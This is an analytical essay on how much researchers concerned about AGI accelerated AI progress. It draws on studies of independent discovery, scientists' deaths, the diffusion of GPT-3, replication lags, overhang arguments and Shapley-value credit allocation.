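Comparisons between famous researchers are biased because they leave out people who achieved little. A proper study would include everyone who joined a laboratory over a few years. It would classify them by what they had said about AGI before they arrived, match them on their earlier records and then measure their contributions.

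Even that study could detect only large effects. Suppose it had 20 concerned and 20 unconcerned researchers, and the natural logarithm of output had a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The margin of error on the difference in mean logarithms would be about 0.62, so the estimated ratio of the two groups' typical output could be wrong by a factor of almost 1.9 in either direction. The study could detect a tenfold difference, but it would often miss a 50% increase caused by the belief.

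### People who changed their minds

Following the same people over time controls for lasting traits, because a person's ability and personality are much the same the year before they become concerned about AGI and the year after. The main difficulty is that a change of belief often comes with a new job. If a researcher's output triples after she becomes concerned and moves to OpenAI, the increase may be due to the processors available there rather than her concern.

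Comparing the researcher with similar people who didn't change their minds can remove part of this effect. Suppose that her output triples, from two units a year to six, while that of colleagues who moved at the same time without becoming concerned grows by a factor of 2.5, from two to five. Her belief then accounts for a factor of only 1.2 (3 / 2.5).

If anything, Hinton and Bengio did less capabilities research after they became concerned about AGI. Bengio redirected his work deliberately. Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so age and retirement would probably have reduced his output anyway. Still, these cases show that concern can reduce a person's contribution to capabilities, and any average for the group should include that effect.

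The Anthropic founder who left start-ups for AI engineering out of concern about safety is an example of the opposite effect, and might otherwise have contributed nothing to AI research. Kaplan also changed fields, after Amodei persuaded him that AI models were very general. Both were presumably just as talented before they switched, but had not yet applied their talents to AI.

In cases like these, belief explains why a researcher works in AI at all, even though her ability determines how much she contributes each year. Suppose a physicist is able enough to produce 4.5 units a year in AI, but switches fields only because of a belief about AGI. She then produces no more than an equally able AI researcher who has never thought about AGI, so a comparison between the two shows no effect of belief. But without that belief, she would have contributed nothing to AI.

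This may be one of the main ways concern about AGI affected capabilities, and nearly every study that compares people already in the field would fail to detect it.

### When openness works through belief

Openness might likewise affect output by changing what people believe. Ngo thinks "intellectual openness" helped the effective altruism community turn towards AI safety more than anything else did, including its usual cost-effectiveness calculations. If he is right, openness is one reason people became concerned about AGI.

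Openness can predict researchers' output even when belief in AGI causes the whole difference. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 very open researchers and 1,000 less open ones, all equally able, 10% of the open researchers come to take AGI seriously, compared with 1% of the others. Everyone who takes it seriously works on a neglected project and produces ten units of output, and everyone else produces one. The open researchers then average 1.9 units, about 1.7 times the less open researchers' average of 1.09.

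Alternatively, openness may make people more productive whatever they believe, with belief in AGI adding nothing. Both explanations predict that open people produce more and that believers produce more than average. But if belief raises productivity, then among equally open people, those who take AGI seriously should produce much more than those who don't. If only openness raises productivity, the two groups should produce about the same amount.

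If taking AGI seriously became common, open people would lose their advantage under the first version, at least until they found another unusual idea to work on, but would keep it under the second. AE Studio's survey can't show which version is right, because everyone in its alignment sample was already working on alignment. A useful survey would measure openness among a wide range of AI researchers, ask when each first took AGI seriously, and link the answers to their output before and after that date.

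## How soon others would have done the same work

AGI-concerned researchers' effect on AI depends on how much later the same advances would have come without them. Other people usually find an important idea eventually, so a researcher's counterfactual contribution is usually to make the idea arrive sooner, and it makes sense to measure that contribution in months or years.

The delay depends on how many other people would have tried. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is the same every year, the average wait is one year divided by that chance. A 50% chance gives an average wait of two years, and a 2.5% chance gives 40 years.

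### How often do people make the same discovery independently?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), and he noticed that people had repeatedly discovered this pattern of independent discovery since the early 19th century. Merton (1963) mentions lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists among those who had drawn attention to it.

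Merton also made the much stronger claim, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. But Merton's claim leaves open how far behind the next discoverer is, and for AI timelines a rival 30 years behind is very different from one three months behind.

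Lists of examples can't show how common multiple discovery is, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers looked through. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that tried to measure the rate:

| What researchers counted | Share with an independent double |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures in a shared database, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
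| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, though Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible |
| US patents disputed because two parties claimed the same invention | 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the 2.5% from the survey, in which 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. He assumed that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects.

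Michaël Bikard looked for "idea twins" by finding pairs of biomedical papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and to be published around the same time, sometimes back to back in the same journal. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that if idea twins are common among the biggest breakthroughs, creativity may be less about being different than about being first. But this count doesn't show how common idea twins are, because the method can find them only among papers with enough citations.

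Clancy used the rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish a lost idea. If the chance of that is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). So a typical paper might have no replacement for decades, though a typical paper has little effect.

More people look for important ideas than for less important ones. In the protein database, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has a 12% chance of going 20 years without being rediscovered.

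Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those whose importance isn't obvious beforehand, since few people look for them. This is close to the neglected-belief argument. If most AI researchers in 2018 didn't expect much from very large language models, scaling was such an idea, and the people who pursued it may have had few rivals. After GPT-3 showed what scale could do, the next step looked important and probably had many potential discoverers.

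### Discoveries with no close rival

In *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked LessWrong users for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He reasoned that a researcher who wants to have a large counterfactual effect should learn from these cases rather than from discoveries that several people made independently. His tentative examples were Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The closest work to Shannon's that he knew of was 20 years older and lacked Shannon's main ideas.

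The replies show how hard it is to be sure of any example. One person quoted Einstein's opinion that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905", and suggested general relativity instead. The only others who came close to it, David Hilbert and Gunnar Nordström, were arguably following Einstein's work in progress. Another reply offered the structure of DNA as a clear case of a discovery others would soon have made, since James Watson and Francis Crick believed their competitors were at most about a year behind.

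Even if nobody else made a discovery, rivals may have been working on it and given up when they saw the result. One participant thought we can be confident that nobody else was close to a discovery only if it was published and then ignored for a long time, as Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity were. But several scientists rediscovered those laws decades later, before Mendel's paper had made much difference. So although Mendel was far ahead of his time, biology might have developed in much the same way without him.

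The same participant suggested other signs that a discovery had no close rival. One is that the obstacle was a lack of money. If somebody starts a billion-dollar institute in a neglected subject and it soon produces major advances, the money probably mattered, unless the donor picked the subject because a breakthrough was already near. OpenAI's work on GPT-3 fits this description fairly well, but the exception also seems to apply, since Baidu had already published scaling laws.

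One suggested example, logical induction, came from the AI safety community. MIRI published it in 2016 as a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The person who suggested this example judged that nobody else had been close to developing the method, but it has had no obvious influence on today's language models. A participant similarly said that nobody else was likely to produce the mathematician John Conway's inventions, but that they led to few later discoveries. A group can therefore make highly original contributions without advancing AI capabilities.

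### What happens when scientists disappear

Seeing what happens when a scientist suddenly stops working is a better test than a list of examples. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compares the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5–8% and didn't recover. The drop was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist, while living nearby made less difference.

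When an eminent scientist dies, each collaborator's output falls by only a few per cent, but the scientist may have had dozens of collaborators. If 50 collaborators each lose 6% of their output, the total is equivalent to losing three more scientists. This total doesn't measure how soon other people made the discoveries that the dead scientist would have made.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 star scientists and their research areas. After a star died, collaborators published much less in those areas, but other scientists published about 8% more than in comparable areas whose stars had survived. Many of these scientists were new to the area, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. So a leading researcher's presence can keep others out, and those who replace a missing researcher may pursue different questions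 rather than finish the same projects.

Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) also used a historical event, the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, which began in 1933. The dismissals were unrelated to the quality of anyone's research, and some departments lost many people while others lost none. Waldinger compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained. Those who had lost colleagues in their own department published no less than those who hadn't, even when the lost colleagues were outstanding.

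But students and departments did suffer. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse when their department lost good professors. When a department's professors were one standard deviation better, its students were 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by about 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. The effect of losing scientists lasted until 1980.

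These results measure Germany's loss, which was larger than the loss to science as a whole because many of the dismissed scientists kept working abroad. The studies of deaths avoid this problem, but they cover life scientists, who mostly work in small teams on separate problems. The developers of a large language model share one very expensive machine, so losing someone who could persuade a company to pay for it might have a far larger effect than 5–8%.

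Research has also diverged when scientists were cut off from each other. During the First World War, scientists on one side cited far fewer papers from the other, and the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas in which Americans did relatively little. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Clancy notes that the most important results may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway. Still, the examples suggest that without people who believed in AGI, the AI field might have spent years getting better at something else, instead of reaching GPT-3 a little later by the same route.

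### Could departures from AI laboratories be studied in the same way?

Researchers often leave AI laboratories, and one could in principle use their departures to estimate how soon others would have done the same work. For example, one could compare the progress of the teams that Amodei and his colleagues left at OpenAI with that of similar teams that lost nobody.

Resignations are harder to interpret than sudden deaths because people choose to resign. They may leave because a project is failing or because a rival has better prospects, and then the project would have slowed down anyway. They also keep working. Anthropic's founders took their knowledge to a competitor, so any slowdown at OpenAI after they left would show the loss to the company rather than to the whole field.

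A useful study would need dated staff lists for each team, evidence of what each person believed about AGI before joining, and a measure of progress that doesn't rely on publications, since the leading companies now publish much less about their best models. The ideal measure would be how much computation each team needed to reach a given performance, taken from internal records.

Studying researchers' departures or absences would work best when the causes have nothing to do with the research. For example, the United States allocates many skilled-worker visas by lottery, so one could compare teams whose recruits won with teams whose recruits lost.

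Sample size would also be a problem. Suppose a team's annual progress typically varies by 50% for unrelated reasons. With 30 departures, the margin of error on the average effect would be about 18 percentage points, too large to detect an effect of the size that Azoulay and his colleagues found. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 380 departures. Thirty would be enough to detect the effect if departures cut a team's progress in half on average, and the strongest versions of the claim about AGI-concerned researchers imply effects that large.

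### How quickly others followed GPT-3

The best-documented case in AI is GPT-3. Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it had a similar design and its training took at least 10²³ operations, about a third of what GPT-3 used. GPT-3 became public in May 2020, and the main events that followed were:

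| Event | Time after GPT-3's publication |
|---|---|
| DeepMind finishes training a better model, Gopher | 7 months |
| Another developer, the Korean company Naver, announces a GPT-3-like model | 12 months |
| Meta completes a deliberate copy, OPT-175B | 23 months |

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its scaling laws, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. He also guessed that GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same interval. He took the first estimate from the second, so the two are not independent.

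Cottier used trends in AI training computation to estimate when someone would have been expected to train a model as large as GPT-3. Extending the trend for language models just before GPT-3 gives a date nine months after GPT-3's, but extending the trend for all AI systems over the same period gives a date 75 months after. Combining several methods, he estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months early.

He then adjusted this figure using what people in the field told him. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to DeepMind's work. A researcher at another laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had moved others forward by about a year. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, wasn't surprised by GPT-3 but found it impressive engineering. She thought somebody would inevitably have built a model that large and that Google had the resources to do it before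 OpenAI did, but she couldn't guess when Google would have made this a priority.

Turc's answer fits Cottier's view of what held companies back. Smaller groups lacked the computing power and the experienced engineers. Google and DeepMind had both, but did not know how useful such models would be or how predictable the benefits of scaling were. If Cottier is right, GPT-3's developers contributed mainly by finding this out and making it public, and a belief about AGI could well have helped them do it.

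DeepMind is a poor example of an independent rival, though. It was already developing earlier versions of Gopher when GPT-3 came out, which suggests that it would soon have built a similar model without OpenAI's paper. But Irving had joined DeepMind months before and had been urging the company to scale up. If he counts as AGI-concerned, then a history without AGI-concerned researchers would lack part of the competition as well as GPT-3, and the delay would be longer than six months.

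Concern about AGI also slowed the spread of these models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly because they worried about giving more people access to a powerful model. A fair estimate of how much researchers concerned about AGI sped up AI would subtract such delays.

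### Why copying is faster than discovery

The replication lag is the time between one group's result and another group's matching result. It is easy to measure, and people often use it to argue that an advance would soon have happened anyway. But the second group usually knew about the first result, and knowing that something can be done makes it much easier to do.

Suppose a laboratory needs eight months to build a certain kind of model and, without outside news, has a 50% chance each year of deciding to build it. On average, it will decide after two years and have the model eight months later. If a rival announces such a model first, the laboratory may start the next day and finish in eight months. The replication lag is then eight months, but the announcement brought the laboratory's own model forward by an average of about two years.

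In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of his study, Cottier estimated that the code for training GPT-3 would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, about two months on its model GPT-NeoX-20B, and Meta only about two weeks on OPT-175B. The code would apparently have helped a company as capable as Meta far less than the news that GPT-3 worked.

The same problem affects the comparison between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning, but it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model's scores kept rising with more training and more time spent reasoning. Any competitor could infer from this that the approach was worth a lot of money.

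DeepSeek might have made the same discovery without o1, since it had published its own reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. But press reports in late 2023 had already described a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning, and they may have influenced DeepSeek's paper. The four-month lag between o1 and DeepSeek's model doesn't show whether an independent discovery would have come in early 2025 or several years later.

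The gap between open and closed models is even weaker evidence of how soon others would have done the same work. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Developers of open models can read about closed models, hire people who built them and train on their outputs. They would lose all of this if the leading developers stopped, and we can't tell from the size of the gap how much that would slow them down.

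A replication lag can also be longer than the time others needed to match a result. Exact copies earn little credit, so capable developers usually build something slightly different. Meta's 23-month lag therefore doesn't mean that the industry needed almost two years to match GPT-3. In general, a short lag is good evidence that others had the resources to make an advance, but weak evidence that they were about to try.

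### A one-off shift or a lasting speed-up?

If a group makes an advance six months early and every later step depends on it, those steps also come six months early, but the rate of progress afterwards is unchanged. A group could instead increase the rate of progress, for example by attracting investors and researchers who stay permanently. The table compares a one-off shift of six months with a 5% increase in the rate of progress.

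| Time to AGI at the old pace | Saved by a one-off shift of 6 months | Saved by 5% faster progress for one year | Saved by 5% faster progress from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6 months | 18 days | 2.9 months |
| 10 years | 6 months | 18 days | 5.7 months |
| 20 years | 6 months | 18 days | 11.4 months |
| 40 years | 6 months | 18 days | 22.9 months |

The lasting increase saves more time only if AGI is more than about ten and a half years away. A company founded in 2010 or 2015 has had longer to affect the growth rate than a paper published in 2024, which is another reason early members of the community may have mattered more than recent ones.

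Christiano guessed that his work temporarily sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, which amounts to a few days. If his work permanently attracted people or money to the field, that estimate would be several times too low, though the effect would still be small. For example, a 0.3% increase that lasted 20 years would amount to about three weeks.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that AI progress is roughly exponential until a research direction runs out, so a small early boost has large consequences later. Replying to critics, one co-author gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which would grow to more than $12 billion after ten years if it compounded at 20% a year.

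The critics answered that compounding does not increase the number of days by which extra investment speeds up the field. Suppose total investment is $100 billion and grows 20% a year. An extra $2 billion puts the field 40 days ahead, because $100 billion takes 40 days to grow to $102 billion. Ten years later, investment is $632 billion instead of $619 billion. The gap has grown to more than $12 billion, but the field is still only 40 days ahead, because investment now grows by that much in 40 days.

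This result doesn't depend on growth being exponential. In any model where the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, skipping ahead by a month brings every later milestone forward by exactly a month. One critic noted that the graph in the post looked alarming because its "small" push equaled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe.

The shift can shrink if progress also depends on things that the early work doesn't speed up. Suppose a new kind of model needs both a better algorithm, which arrives in 2020, and cheaper chips, which arrive in 2023. Finding the algorithm in 2019 instead would not make the model arrive any sooner. The shift can also grow if people see an early success and invest more than they ever would have otherwise. The post could have made this argument without relying on exponential growth, and extra investment is the more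 plausible way for a small early push to have a large effect.

### Does slower progress now mean faster progress later?

Christiano thinks that faster progress later makes up for much of any delay. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer, and that progress would have been slower at first but faster and more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. AI researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang.

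He makes the same argument about scaling, that developers who hold back will later scale up faster from a lower level of spending. He would much rather the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. A developer that spends $1 billion can probably find ten times as much soon afterwards, and the next system could be far more powerful before anyone has adjusted to the first. At $10 billion, another tenfold increase is much harder to finance.

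Christiano also doubts that extra time early on was worth much. He expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, and he says little work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018. On this view, someone who sped up AI by a week in 2018 took away a week in which few people would have done useful safety work.

"Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve" replies that eliminating an overhang and discovering new capabilities are the same activity. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which it says a small circle of people around the game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before the technique became widely known and laboratories began to train models to use it. It argues that this delay slowed progress a great deal, so spreading the knowledge earlier would have brought danger closer. Critics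 asked what evidence showed that the delay had slowed progress "drastically", and pointed out that Christiano had never denied that closing an overhang advances capabilities.

A commenter who was more sympathetic to the post described the best case for Christiano's argument. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and that pressing a button makes five years of research happen at once, followed by five years with no research. Pressing it gives people five extra years to study more advanced systems without making AGI arrive sooner. At the other extreme, closing the overhang might be the only step left before AGI, in which case closing it would be a disaster. To be confident that closing an overhang is beneficial, one needs to be almost sure that someone else would soon have closed it anyway, and that closing it early won't attract more money or lead to further discoveries.

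ChatGPT shows how hard the last condition is to meet, since it closed a gap between what models could do and what the public expected but also set off a race. No one has measured well how much of a delay the field later makes up. The accounts of how AI might have developed without DeepMind or OpenAI also depend on that amount.

The group's multiple depends heavily on how soon others would have done the same work. Suppose that GPT-3 came six months early and that its 31 authors share the credit equally, so that each saved about 5.9 days. Over the four years from 2017 to 2020, an equal share of progress in a field of 20,000 people was about 0.07 days. The authors' multiple is therefore about 80 if AGI also comes six months sooner. If the field would have made up five of those six months without the early GPT-3, AGI comes only one month sooner and the multiple is about 13. Both figures leave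 out the others who made GPT-3 possible. Like the multiple for Christiano, they are ratios of a counterfactual effect to an average share of the work.

### How to divide the credit between rivals

Another objection in the same post doesn't depend on compounding. If every alignment researcher decides that a piece of capabilities work doesn't matter because someone else would soon do it, their "marginal accelerations would quickly add up".

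Suppose that either of two laboratories could have made an advance, and that if one had not existed, the other would have made it at the same time. Each laboratory then has a counterfactual contribution of zero, but their joint contribution is 100%, because there would have been no advance if neither had existed.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. A participant's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the participants could arrive one at a time. Whichever of the two laboratories arrives first adds the whole advance, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half of the advance.

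| Situation | Each laboratory's counterfactual contribution | Each laboratory's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either laboratory is enough | 0 | ½ |
| The advance needs both | 1 | ½ |

When the advance needs both laboratories, each has a counterfactual contribution of 100%, so the contributions add up to 200%. The same is true of the two indispensable founders in the debate about ChatGPT. Shapley values divide the credit so that the shares always add up to 100%.

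The rule also works for delays. Suppose that one laboratory makes an advance at the start of 2020, a second would have made it six months later, and the rest of the field would have needed until the start of 2024. The first laboratory's counterfactual contribution is six months and the second's is zero, but together they bring the advance forward by four years. The first laboratory adds four years if it is counted before the second and six months if it is counted after, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.25 years. The second adds 3.5 years if it is counted first and nothing if it is counted after, so its Shapley value is 1.75 years.

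If people concerned about AGI run both laboratories, their community saved the field four years of work. A replication lag of six months would be accurate but would badly understate the community's effect.

The right rule depends on the question. A researcher deciding whether to take a job at one of these laboratories should ask what would change as a result. That is a counterfactual question, but the answer must allow for others who reason in the same way. Someone estimating how much sooner AGI will arrive because of the whole community should also use a counterfactual, but remove everyone in the community at once. The Shapley value suits the per-head multiple because that multiple compares shares of total progress, which must add up to 100%.

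Even the Shapley value depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose that two concerned laboratories and one unconcerned laboratory could each have made the same advance at the same time. If each laboratory counts as a participant, the two concerned ones together get two-thirds of the credit. If the concerned community counts as a single participant, it gets half. Without the community, the third laboratory would still have made the advance at the same time, so the community's counterfactual contribution is zero. If the community makes up 1% of the field, its contribution to this advance is therefore 67, 50 or 0 times its share of the field, depending on the method.
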